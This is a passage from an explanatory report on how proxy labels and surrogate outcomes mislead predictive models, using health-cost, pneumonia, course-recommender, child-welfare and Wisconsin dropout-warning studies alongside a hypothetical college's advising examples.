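The biases can also combine. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the health-cost data and compared patients in the care programme with everyone else. Here a false positive is a patient with high costs but not high need, and a false negative is a patient with high need but not high costs.

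| Patients | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not enrolled | 37% | 39% |
| Enrolled | 64% | 13% |

One explanation is that enrolled patients got closer attention, which raised their costs at any given level of need. If so, a model retrained on these records could treat costs caused by the programme as evidence that patients need it. The comparison doesn't prove that the programme caused the difference, because enrolled patients may have differed from the others to begin with.

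Researchers who test how people work with predictive models mostly ignore these problems. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments and found that in 66 of them, the researchers treated the recorded outcome as the one that mattered, gave the person and the model the same information, and assumed that decisions didn't affect outcomes. Good results in such an experiment are weak evidence that a tool will improve advising.

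Before buying a system, it is useful to run what Chouldechova and colleagues call the Oracle Test. You imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly, and ask what would still worry you. Harrow Creek's label fails, because even a perfect model would count Irene's transfer as a loss. The test is free and needs no data, but it only catches problems that somebody thinks of, and checking the label against outside data can catch others.

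### When the records are right but the conditions are wrong

In 1995 Rich Caruana was on a team building models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. His neural network predicted deaths well, scoring 0.86 where guessing would score 0.5. A second program, trained on the same data, produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

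The hospital had recorded the deaths correctly. Patients with asthma were less likely to die because doctors knew they were in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent some of these patients home.

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses the asthma case to argue that decision-makers often need to predict an outcome under conditions that the data don't record. The doctors wanted to know who would die if every patient got the same care, but the data showed who died when doctors gave the sickest patients more care. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias and distinguishes it from label bias, which he takes to mean error in the labels themselves. Under the broader definition given earlier, the asthma case is also label bias,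 because recorded deaths understated the danger for one kind of patient in particular.

The distinction affects the remedy. The health-cost tool improved when its makers replaced cost with a better label. Better records of deaths or more data from the same hospital would not have helped the pneumonia model, because doctors there would have kept treating asthma patients differently. Withholding that treatment to get cleaner data would have been unethical.

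Tal compares the problem to measuring time. The official definition of the second assumes a caesium atom that nothing disturbs, a condition no laboratory can achieve. Physicists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from this ideal and include the uncertainty when they report its accuracy. Tal wants the makers of medical models to similarly state which conditions they are holding equal, investigate how real care differed from those conditions, and report accuracy against the outcome that doctors need.

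This is harder in hospitals than with atomic clocks, where physicists have good theories of what disturbs an atom and agree on what they are trying to measure. Tal accepts that patients, doctors and insurers may want different things held equal, and that choosing between them takes judgement and knowledge of the field. He also acknowledges that methods for reporting this kind of uncertainty in machine learning are at an early stage.

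An early warning system could easily repeat the asthma mistake. Suppose Harrow Creek has always given a personal tutor to students who grew up in foster care, and 90% of them return for a second year. A model trained on those records would rate such students as low-risk, and a college short of money might use the scores to justify cutting the tutors. Before using the model, Harrow Creek should list the extra help that past students received and ask advisers which groups got most of it. If the model rates one of those groups as unusually low-risk, the help may be the reason.

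### When extra data make the predictions worse

Model builders usually include all the data they can get, assuming that unhelpful data will have no effect on the model. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when the label is a biased measure of the good, extra data can make predictions of the good worse, even though they generally improve predictions of the label.

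Their main example is crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If where people live has little effect on whether they offend, the person in the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer crimes, because fewer crimes there lead to the same number of arrests. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but pushes its predictions of crime in the wrong direction.

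The same thing could happen at Harrow Creek. Take 200 students whose records are otherwise identical, half of whom live near the state university.

| | Near the state university | Far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 100 | 100 |
| Students who transfer | 30 | 5 |
| Students who drop out of education | 10 | 15 |
| Risk score without distance | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Risk score with distance | 0.40 | 0.20 |

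Including distance makes the model better at predicting who will leave Harrow Creek. But if advisers have time to call 100 students, they will now call the ones who live near the university. They will reach 10 of the 25 who will drop out, compared with the 12 or 13 they would reach by picking 100 names at random.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general formula for the change in error, measured as the average squared difference between prediction and outcome:

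change in error on the good = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2 × E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

Here Y is the good (or, in this example, the harm to be avoided), Y′ is the label, X is the data already in the model, Z is the extra data, and Ŷ is the new model's prediction. E means an average. The first two terms together give the improvement in predicting the label, which is never negative. The last term measures whether, among people with the same X, those with higher predictions tend to have higher values of Y.

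At Harrow Creek the improvement on the label is 0.01 and the covariance is −0.0025, so the error in predicting who drops out rises by 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015. More generally, extra data help predict the good only if the covariance is more than half the improvement on the label. If the extra data are related to the label and the good in opposite directions, a linear model will predict the good better without them.

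The researchers also tried this on a synthetic version of the hospital data, released by Obermeyer's team to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 predictors and one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic details. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size they examined, and selected more Black patients.

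The formula is hard to apply because it includes the good itself, which an organisation usually can't observe. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the good for a small sample, or testing the model under a range of plausible assumptions. They also show that if the label differs from the good only by random error, more data generally help, so a small model isn't automatically better.

Where a better label exists, changing the label is usually wiser than dropping data. If Harrow Creek matched its leavers to national enrolment records and trained the model on dropping out of education, the scores would be 0.10 for students near the university and 0.15 for those far away. Distance would then help target the calls, and the same 100 calls would reach 15 of the 25 students expected to drop out. National records would stop the college from treating Irene as a dropout, though they wouldn't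 settle whether Bridget was right to take the boatyard job.

### Four course recommenders and one student

Course recommenders search for the advice that scores best on some objective, so the objective directly affects the advice students get. Researchers have built recommenders around quite different objectives.

Xu, Xing and van der Schaar (2015), in *Personalized Course Sequence Recommendations*, aimed mainly to shorten the time students take to graduate. Their program first works out every combination of courses that a student could have passed by the end of each term, given the prerequisites and the timetable. It then works backwards from the last term to find the choices with the highest expected reward. In one version the reward is T − t + 1, where T is the maximum number of terms and t is the term in which the student graduates. With a limit of 15 terms, graduating in term 12 earns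 4 points and graduating in term 11 earns 5. The student's choice of electives does not otherwise affect this reward.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 19 engineering courses at UCLA, assuming a 10% chance of failing each one. The expected time to finish was 6.4 terms when most courses ran twice a year, and 9.3 when most ran once. A college that wants students to graduate sooner might therefore gain more by running required courses more often than by buying a recommender. A second stage of the method uses the grades of similar past students to choose among course sequences. Many students in the data had also taken courses outside the curriculum, such as art. The method doesn't recommend these, although Xu and colleagues note that students could fit them into the lighter terms.

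In *Will this Course Increase or Decrease Your GPA?*, Morsy and Karypis (2019) wanted a course recommender that would protect students' grades as well as help them graduate on time. They defined a "good" course as one in which a student's grade was at least as high as that student's previous average, and trained the recommender to favour good courses over bad ones. On 16 years of data from the University of Minnesota, a version that ignored grades recommended about 50% of the courses in which students did worse than their average, while the grade-aware version recommended about 21%. The grade-aware version also recommended fewer of the good courses, 40% instead of 45%.

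Morsy and Karypis say their method only slightly favours easier courses, but the effect seems more than slight. The average grade in the courses it recommended was 3.56, compared with 3.24 for the version that ignored grades and 3.50 for all courses. The 0.32 gap between the two versions is about the difference between a B and a B+. The definition also penalises ambitious choices. A student with a 3.7 average who earns a 3.3 in organic chemistry has taken a "bad" course, however much she learned.

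In *Goal-based Course Recommendation*, Jiang, Pardos and Wei (2019) let the student choose the goal. She names a course she wants to take later and the grade she hopes for, either an A or a B. The program lists the courses she could take beforehand, removes those in which her predicted grade is below the one she chose, and ranks the rest by her predicted chance of success in the target course.

Jiang and colleagues tested the program on records from the University of California, Berkeley, using ten historically difficult courses. Among students who earned at least a B in one of these courses, 58% had taken a course the term before that the program would have recommended, compared with about 36% of students who did worse. This is encouraging but doesn't show that the recommended courses caused the better grades. The researchers point out that students who take an honours course tend to do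 well afterwards because they were already strong students.

*SmartCourse* (2025) describes an AI adviser whose main score is the share of its recommendations that meet an unfulfilled degree requirement. The test used 25 questions and the record of one student, who still had 18 required courses to take. An adviser could get a perfect score by naming any of the 18, whether or not the course suited the student or answered the question.

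To see how much the objective matters, suppose Bridget comes back to Harrow Creek after two years at the boatyard. She means to finish her business degree, but she now wants to design boats and hopes to take the college's one course in fluid mechanics in the spring. Her average is 3.2, and she has time for one course this autumn:

- **Business Law** is required for her degree and won't run again for two years. She would probably get a 3.0.
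- **Sports Marketing** is an elective. She would probably get a 3.8.
- **Calculus** is the usual preparation for fluid mechanics. She would probably get a 3.0, which is a B.

| Objective | Advice to Bridget | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate as soon as possible | Business Law | Preparation for fluid mechanics |
| Keep her average up | Sports Marketing | Preparation for fluid mechanics, and perhaps two years' progress on her degree |
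| Get a B in fluid mechanics | Calculus | Perhaps two years' progress on her degree |
| Meet a degree requirement | Business Law, or any other required course on offer | Preparation for fluid mechanics |

Small changes to the settings matter too. If Bridget raised her goal to an A in fluid mechanics, the goal-based program would no longer give her the advice she most needed, which was to take Calculus, because it wouldn't predict an A for her in that course either.

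Calculus fits Harrow Creek's statement of purpose best, because it leads towards the work Bridget wants. But a student running out of money might reasonably choose Business Law. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that each extra year at a public four-year college costs $22,826 in tuition, fees and living expenses. Surveys cited in *Skill-based Explanations for Serendipitous Course Recommendation* (2025) find that students also choose courses for interest, career plans and social reasons, so no single objective is likely to suit everyone.

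A college could show students which objective produced each recommendation and let them switch between objectives. Bridget could then see that Calculus might delay her degree, and decide whether fluid mechanics was worth the wait. She would still need a human adviser to suggest transferring to a college that teaches naval architecture, because all of these recommenders choose from a single institution's courses.

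## Testing whether the proxy tracks the good

If a recommender steers Harrow Creek's students towards courses with generous marking, their grades will rise, but they may not learn any more. The college needs to know what happens to learning when a new practice raises grades. Most people would test the proxy by checking whether students with better grades know more. They tend to, and the check is worth making because a proxy unrelated to the good is useless, but the correlation only describes students under the college's existing practices.

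### Why correlation is not enough

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them hoping to prevent deaths. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), researchers first found a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly gave the patient either that drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 assigned to a matching placebo. The drugs improved the proxy but more than doubled the death rate, probably because they could trigger fatal heart rhythms.

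A college could make a similar mistake with course completion. Suppose Harrow Creek gives all its students the same test at the end of each year, whether or not they completed their courses, and pays outsiders to mark it. Completers average 70 and everyone else averages 50. If 60% of students complete their courses, the mean score is 0.60 × 70 + 0.40 × 50 = 62. The next year, completion rises to 75%. If both groups kept their old averages, the mean would rise to 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 50 = 65.

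But completion rose because lecturers lowered the pass mark, as studies of grade inflation suggest some colleges have done. Out of every 100 students, 15 now pass with knowledge that would have failed them the year before. Say those 15 average 58 on the test. Moving them from the failing group to the completers lowers the average of both groups. Students have learned the same amount as before, so the overall mean is still 62. If students also work less because passing is easier, and every score drops by 3 points, the mean falls to 59.

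| | Completion | Completers' average | Others' average | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 60% | 70 | 50 | 62 |
| Naive forecast | 75% | 70 | 50 | 65 |
| Lower pass mark, same learning | 75% | 67.6 | 45.2 | 62 |
| Lower pass mark, less effort | 75% | 64.6 | 42.2 | 59 |

The correlation between completion and test scores would not reveal the problem. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation is about 0.65 both before and after the change, even if students have learned less. The score gap between completers and other students widens from 20 points to 22.4.

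The forecast of 65 could be right for a different programme. If tutoring had brought the 15 extra completers up to the standard of the others, and the students who still failed averaged 50, the mean would be 65. The same rise in completion can therefore come with more learning or less, depending on what caused it.

### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that a surrogate should meet. Once you know the surrogate, knowing whether someone received the intervention should tell you nothing more about the outcome you care about. In symbols:

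P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X)

Here Y is the good, S is the proxy, W is the intervention, and X is what you knew about the person beforehand, such as age or school grades. The vertical bar means "given".

Completion fails this test at Harrow Creek. If half the courses had lowered their pass marks, completers would average 67.6 in those courses and 70 in the others. Someone who knew that a student had completed a course could therefore predict the student's score better if they also knew the pass mark.

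One way the condition can fail is that the intervention affects the good by a route that bypasses the proxy, as the heart drugs did. Similarly, smaller classes may raise pupils' later earnings partly by improving skills such as persistence, which test scores don't fully capture. A forecast based on scores alone would then be too low.

A hidden common cause can also break the condition, even when the whole effect runs through the proxy. Suppose motivated students log in to the course website more often and are more likely to graduate. Harrow Creek starts sending reminders, and logins go up. A forecast based on old records would include some of the benefit of motivation in the estimated effect of each extra login, even though the reminders didn't make students more motivated. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that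 such confounding leads to overestimates of long-term effects. In the worst case, short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

### Combining several early outcomes

One proxy rarely captures everything an intervention does, so it often helps to use several. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine early outcomes according to how well they predict the long-term outcome. Their method needs data from an experiment that records who received the programme and their early outcomes, as well as older records that include both the same early outcomes and the long-term one.

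The surrogate index is the long-term result you would predict for someone from the older records:

index(s, x) = average of Y among past people with S = s and X = x

The estimated effect of the programme is the average index among people who received it, minus the average among those who did not. In the simplest, linear case, you multiply the programme's effect on each early outcome by that outcome's weight in the old records and add up the results. Suppose that, years before anyone in the trial graduates, a tutoring trial at Harrow Creek raises maths marks by 4 points and writing marks by 2. In past classes, each extra point in maths went with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in writing with 0.3. The estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

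The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** People who received the programme were otherwise comparable with those who did not, after allowing for what the researchers knew about them beforehand. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy.** The early outcomes together meet Prentice's condition.
- **Comparability.** People with the same early outcomes and background have the same long-term prospects in the experiment as in the older records. This would fail if Harrow Creek's old records came from a time when a maths mark of 70 was harder to get.

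Using more early outcomes makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises clicks on an advertisement without making anyone want the product. Someone who also measured time spent on the seller's website would be less likely to mistake the extra clicks for a sign of future sales. They suggest that several tests could similarly reduce the problem of teachers preparing pupils for one test at the expense of everything else. How much this helps depends on which outcomes you add. Harrow Creek could combine completion, grades and credits earned, but a lower pass mark might raise all three.

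Athey and colleagues also prove that the core assumptions have no testable implications in these two datasets, because no one's record contains all of the programme, the early outcomes and the long-term result. A college therefore can't tell from an index's good fit that the index is safe to use. To check, the college needs at least one past programme for which it knows all three.

California's GAIN job-training programme provided this kind of test, with nine years of results from four sites. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results and estimated them from Riverside's early results and the records of Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. Six quarters of data were enough to closely estimate the programme's actual long-term effect on employment. The standard error was also 35% smaller than with the long-term results themselves, because the index leaves out changes in people's working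 lives that had nothing to do with the programme.

This is good evidence that early employment can stand in for later employment. It is weaker evidence that the same would hold for a new programme, because all four sites were in one state and belonged to the same programme, which makes comparability easier to satisfy. Athey and colleagues propose that researchers build a library of early outcomes that have matched long-term effects in several studies. Colleges could contribute to such a library for advising, provided they kept following students after the trials ended.

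An index can also help an organisation decide whom to target. In the business experiment in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index estimated the effect on 18-month revenue about as well as the actual revenue figures did. Choosing customers by their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing approach.

Buyers should ask vendors what they mean by a "surrogate index". *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that people working in industry also used the term loosely for any short-term effect that they read as an estimate of a long-term one. The simplest version multiplies the early effect on a measure by a conversion factor. A vendor that found a 2-point rise in spring enrolment and reported a 2-point rise in graduation would be using a factor of 1.

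### The four checks in proxymate

Organisations with some data on both the proxy and the good can check one against the other. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a free software package that groups 46 such checks into four levels. The Harrow Creek examples below use course marks as a proxy for scores on the fixed test.

| Check | Question for Harrow Creek | What to do if it fails |
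|---|---|---|
| Representative data | Do the students who sat the test resemble all the students the marks will cover? | Give more weight to under-represented students, or test more of them |
| Individual agreement | Do students with higher marks get higher test scores? | Adjust marks that are consistently too high. Replace marks that rank students badly |
| Agreement on the estimate | Do marks and test scores agree on how much a tutoring programme helped? | Correct the estimate using students who have both |
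| Stability across settings | Did they also agree for earlier programmes, other departments and other years? | Adjust for a consistent error, or report more uncertainty if the error varies |

A proxy can pass one check and fail another. Marks that are too high for some students and too low for others might still give an accurate average, because the errors cancel out. Marks that are accurate for most students could still give a wrong estimate of tutoring's effect if tutors also helped with the assignments that count towards the mark.

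When the overall estimate is biased, the package can use a correction called prediction-powered inference:

corrected estimate = proxy average for everyone + (true average in the sample − proxy average in the sample)

Suppose Harrow Creek uses marks to predict the test scores of all 1,000 students in a year, and the predictions average 66. It then tests a random 100 of them. Their predicted average was 65 and their actual average is 60, so the corrected estimate for the whole college is 66 + (60 − 65) = 61. Testing 100 students costs a tenth as much as testing everyone, so a small college may be able to afford a direct measure of learning.

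The correction isn't always an improvement, because a small sample adds random error. Darmon and colleagues prove that the correction reduces the average squared error only if the proxy's bias is larger than the standard deviation of the individual errors divided by the square root of the sample size. If individual errors at Harrow Creek have a standard deviation of 10 points, the threshold with 100 students is 10 ÷ √100 = 1 point. With four students it would be 5 points, so correcting a 5-point bias would not reduce the average squared error.

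Stability is the hardest property for a small organisation to check. The package treats results from fewer than five past settings as unreliable, and its estimates usually stabilise with ten or more. Harrow Creek is unlikely to have run ten comparable advising programmes and tested the students in each. It would have to pool results with other colleges or admit that it doesn't know whether the relation holds elsewhere.

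### Meta's production cases

The package's four authors work at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and report using it on six of the company's problems.

| Measure Meta wanted | Why it needed a proxy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue after unpaid bills | The final figure takes at least 60 days | Accepted for deciding whether to go ahead |
| Customer actions credited to an advertisement over a long period | The figure takes 21 days, and teams wanted an answer in 7 | Accepted, and used in about 7,000 experiments a year |
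| Mobile app performance | Meta could not run the experiments on ordinary users, so it ran them on employees | Corrected, then accepted |
| Types of user account | People have to label the accounts | Accepted for reporting trends |
| Scams on a messaging platform | Experts have to review the accounts | Every candidate rejected |
| Quality of advertisements | The data do not identify individual users | Every candidate rejected |

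In the unpaid-bills case, a model predicted the final figure soon after each experiment. The team checked the predictions against the eventual results in 27 comparisons from 22 experiments. The predictions were poor for individual customers but much better for whole experiments. On average, a predicted effect of 1 corresponded to an actual effect of 0.98, and the predicted and actual effects had the same sign in 23 of the 27 comparisons. Meta now uses the model to decide whether a change helps or hurts, and waits for the final figure when it needs to know the size of the effect. Getting the direction wrong in four of 27 comparisons may be acceptable for a billing change but would be less so for a decision about a child's safety.

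The scam case shows why the data need to be representative. Meta had more than a million accounts to assess, and experts had labelled about 42,000 of them. Most of the labelled accounts came from a review queue, where suspicious accounts were far more common than on the platform as a whole. Experts classed 31.9% of the labelled accounts as scams. Reweighting the sample to match the platform lowered the estimate to 3.0%, but this was uncertain because the reweighting relied heavily on a few unusual accounts.

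The candidate proxies were a larger human review and two classifiers built on language models. The human review agreed closely with the experts on the labelled accounts, but on the reweighted data it caught only 17.3% of scams, while the classifiers caught 31.6% and 30.1%. Prediction-powered inference did not fix the human review's estimate. It gave a scam rate of 10.7%, because it corrected the proxy to match the experts on a misleading sample. Meta rejected all three proxies and began work on a combination of proxies.

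In the advertising case, the rejection stopped Meta from deploying a model that would have used a biased measure of advertisement quality to personalise advertisements. Early warning systems need this kind of check too. If Harrow Creek tested its predictions only on students who came to the advising office, it could get excellent results and still miss most of the students who were about to leave.

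These cases come from a company evaluating its own tool, and the figures were altered to protect confidential information, although the paper says their relative sizes and the conclusions still hold. It doesn't report how many of the accepted proxies later led to bad decisions. The checks also only compare a proxy with whatever outcome the organisation supplies, so they can show that an early revenue figure predicts a later one without showing that the product is good for the people who use it. Similarly, a college that tested first-term enrolment against second-year enrolment wouldn't learn whether its courses were good for students.

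### How often the proxy leads to the right decision

An organisation may care less about the exact size of a change's effect than about whether to launch the change. In *PROXIMA*, Amudala (2026) tests how often a proxy leads to the same decision as the long-term outcome, using 80 experiments simulated from two public data sets, one on advertising and one on video recommendations. Launching a change whenever the best proxy improved gave the right decision 98.4% of the time, averaged across the two data sets.

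That figure is much less impressive than it sounds, because launching everything without consulting the proxy would have scored the same. The long-term outcome improved in all 50 advertising experiments and in 29 of the 30 video experiments. Amudala made the advertising experiments by splitting one large trial into random pieces, so it's unsurprising that their results agree. PROXIMA combines correlation, agreement on direction and consistency between groups of users into one reliability score, but correlation alone led to the same choice of proxy.

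The question is still useful if you compare the proxy with the simplest alternative. Suppose Harrow Creek has tried 20 teaching programmes, and 12 raised scores on the fixed test. Keeping all 20 would be the right decision for 12 of them. If keeping only the programmes that raised completion would give the right decision for 13, completion adds almost nothing.

Netflix's real experiments provide a harder test. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compares decisions based on a surrogate index with decisions based on two months of results. Of the changes the index would have approved, 79% showed a significant benefit after two months. The index would have approved 65% of all the changes that showed such a benefit. A company might accept those odds in return for faster decisions, but a college should first consider which mistake is worse. Dropping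 a tutoring programme that works could leave some students without degrees, while keeping a useless one mostly wastes money.

PROXIMA also looks for groups in which the proxy is misleading. The proxy's effect within a group contradicted the overall long-term effect 68% of the time in the video data and 13% of the time in the advertising data. Checking groups separately is sensible, but PROXIMA compares each group's proxy with the long-term result for everyone. If a programme helped most students and harmed those who worked nights, a proxy that correctly detected the harm would count as a failure. Harrow Creek should compare night workers' marks with their own test scores.

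### Child welfare scores and hospital records

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps child welfare staff in the Pittsburgh area decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. It predicts whether a child will enter foster care. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* gives the tool's accuracy as 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. But the county partly decides which children enter foster care, so a model could score well by predicting the county's habits, including any prejudice.

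The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that it dropped this outcome because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2020) linked the scores to records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital so that they could test the scores against an outcome the county didn't decide. The study covered 47,305 children reported to the county between 2010 and 2016.

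| Children per 100 with a hospital visit for | Highest-scoring 5% | Lowest-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The researchers also compared the scores with visits for cancer and found no association. This makes it less likely that high-scoring children were simply in worse overall health or came from families who used the hospital more. The scores seem to identify children at greater risk of harm.

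The results don't settle how well the tool serves children. Even in the highest-scoring group, 98 in 100 children had no recorded visit for an abuse injury, and hospital records miss neglect that doesn't cause an injury. Doctors decide which injuries to record as abuse, and they may share some of the county's biases. Three of the study's authors had also written the tool's 2019 methodology report.

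The research centre's summary adds that the tool was particularly sensitive to risk among White children, and suggests this may mean the child protection system protects them too little. It may also mean the scores are a weaker guide to the safety of Black children, who made up about 60% of the sample. Either possibility is a reason to check the scores separately for each group.

Harrow Creek could use the design to compare its risk scores with an outcome its own staff don't control, such as whether former students are enrolled anywhere or earning a living three years later. It could also include an outcome the scores shouldn't predict, to check whether the model is picking up something other than risk.

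### When staying enrolled does help

Students who stay in college usually earn more later, but they also tend to have had better grades and more money to begin with. To find out whether staying itself raises earnings, researchers need a cause of leaving that has little to do with the students' own characteristics. Ost, Pan and Webber (2016), in *The Returns to College Persistence for Marginal Students*, used the rules for dismissing students with low grades at 13 public universities in Ohio. The typical rule requires a student already on probation to reach an average of 2.0. A student with 1.99 is very similar to one with 2.01, but is more likely to have to leave.

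Falling just below the cut-off lowered the chance of enrolling the next term by about 16 percentage points and the chance of earning a bachelor's degree by about 10. Seven to twelve years after starting college, students just below the cut-off earned about 5% less a week than those just above it (the paper gives both 4.5% and 5.6%). Most students below the cut-off could stay because the universities granted many appeals, so the 5% is an average that includes them as well as the students who left.

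If the whole difference came from the roughly one in six students whose enrolment changed, they lost about 30% of their earnings. That is a large loss for a difference of little more than a year of college, even allowing for their lower chance of a degree, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The data also miss people who moved out of Ohio or worked for themselves, though Ost and colleagues found no sign that these gaps explained the result.

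When the proxy is measured also matters. In the published version, Ost, Pan and Webber (2018) found that dismissed students earned more at first, because they were working while the others studied, and also saved on tuition. The students who stayed recovered their costs within eight years, with a return of 4.1%. A college that judged its dismissal policy by earnings after one year would have concluded that dismissal was good for students.

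For students close to dismissal, then, staying enrolled does appear to lead to a better-paid working life. This gives an adviser a good reason to help a second-year student with an average of 1.95 to appeal, but it doesn't justify a general retention target. The researchers left out first-year students because the dismissal rules had no visible effect on whether they returned the next term, and those are the students counted in Harrow Creek's retention rate. The result also concerns people who would have stayed if the university had let them. Bridget was passing her courses and chose to leave for a permanent job, and nobody in the study faced quite that choice.

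## Testing whether the advice changes outcomes

Even when staying enrolled is good for a student, an early warning system helps only if its warnings help more students stay. Suppose Harrow Creek's software flags 200 entrants, and 60% of them return the following year, compared with 90% of the students it didn't flag. The gap shows that the model can sort students by risk, but not whether the advisers' calls led more students to stay, because the flagged students were already at greater risk of leaving.

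Comparing flagged students with each other also doesn't show whether the calls helped. If 75% of those who answered the adviser's call came back and only 45% of the others did, the calls may have made a difference, or students who had already decided to leave may have stopped answering their phones.

The college needs to know what would have happened to the same students without a call. It can't observe that for any one student, but it can estimate it for a group. If the advisers have time to call only 100 of the 200 students, the college can choose the 100 by lottery and compare the two groups' return rates, keeping students who never picked up in the called group.

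Successful advice can make a model look worse. If the advisers persuaded every flagged student to return, all the software's warnings would seem mistaken. Predictions also become more accurate as a course goes on, but less useful because there is less time to help. Howard, Meehan and Parnell (2017), in *Contrasting Prediction Methods for Early Warning Systems at Undergraduate Level*, predicted the final marks of 136 students on a statistics course in Dublin. By week 6 of 12, their predictions were off by an average of about 6.5 percentage points. They recommended acting in week 5 or 6, while there was still time to help, rather than waiting for more accurate predictions. They measured how accuracy improved but not how quickly the value of help declined, so their choice of week is partly a guess.

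Lotteries aren't always possible. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) describes a shift towards methods that approximate a randomised trial using data from normal operations, after early reviews of warning systems found mixed effects. Researchers used one of these methods in Wisconsin.

### Pupils on either side of a cut-off

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System is a good test case because, as Perdomo and colleagues found, it sorts pupils well by risk. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and about 70% of high-risk pupils. The system labels about 11% of pupils high-risk each year, and the state recommends that schools attend to them first.

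To find out whether the high-risk label changed anything, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, as Ost and colleagues did with Ohio's dismissal rules. This design compares otherwise similar people just above and just below a cut-off. The software estimates each pupil's probability of graduating on time and adds a margin of error, usually about 0.03. It labels the pupil high-risk if the total is below 0.785.

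Pupils with higher scores graduate more often anyway, so the researchers fitted a separate line on each side and measured the jump between the lines at the cut-off:

graduation = a + τ × flag + b × distance + c × distance × flag

Here flag is 1 for pupils with the high-risk label and 0 for the others, distance is how far the pupil's score is from the cut-off, and τ is the jump. If the label led schools to give effective help, τ should be positive.

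Perdomo's team estimated a jump of 4.8 percentage points in the graduation rate, using 1,888 pupils very close to the cut-off (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). A gain of that size would be valuable, since it is roughly the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the data are compatible with no effect or a small harm. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* reports that the system had no effect on graduation, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

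The estimate covers only pupils near the cut-off, so it is weak evidence about a pupil with a 40% chance of graduating. It also compares the high-risk label with the moderate-risk one, and schools may have helped some moderate-risk pupils too. Randomised trials of similar systems are not much more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues cite one with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils. After a year, the schools that adopted a warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but no detectable change in suspensions or low grades.

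How schools used the labels may explain some of this. One superintendent told The Markup that the state "just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" In Racine, middle schools once used the scores to choose pupils for a programme that sent disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. Former pupils said a high-risk label was discouraging, so a warning could do harm as well as good.

The Markup also reports that when the system predicts a pupil won't graduate on time, it is wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. The high-risk label is still informative, because about 30% of pupils who receive it don't finish on time, three times the state average. But a teacher who reads a red mark as a forecast of failure will usually be mistaken.

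### Whether Wisconsin needed individual scores

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed to score individual pupils. They trained one model on all the available data, including test scores and attendance, and another only on facts about each pupil's school and district, such as size, spending and average income. Of the 11% of pupils that the first model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time. For the second model, the figure was 68%.

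The individual model was better at finding future dropouts, but the researchers argue that the difference hardly matters. If tutoring adds 5 percentage points to each pupil's chance of graduating, 1,000 places produce 50 extra graduates whichever model is used to select the pupils. Individual data would matter more if many of the pupils selected by the simpler model were almost certain to graduate anyway, since tutoring can barely raise a 99% chance.

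This argument holds only if help works equally well in both groups, which nobody has shown. It also depends on how segregated Wisconsin's schools are. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, and the researchers warn against applying the result to somewhere as different as New York City. The simpler model also misses struggling pupils in good schools. But it suggests remedies that a list of names doesn't, such as smaller classes or better buildings.

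The individual scores also underestimated White pupils' chances of graduating more than other pupils'. Among pupils with an 80% chance, White pupils scored about 0.35 and other pupils about 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached these White pupils before other pupils with the same chance of graduating. The state had introduced the system to narrow its racial gaps in graduation, and nobody knows whether this problem widened them.

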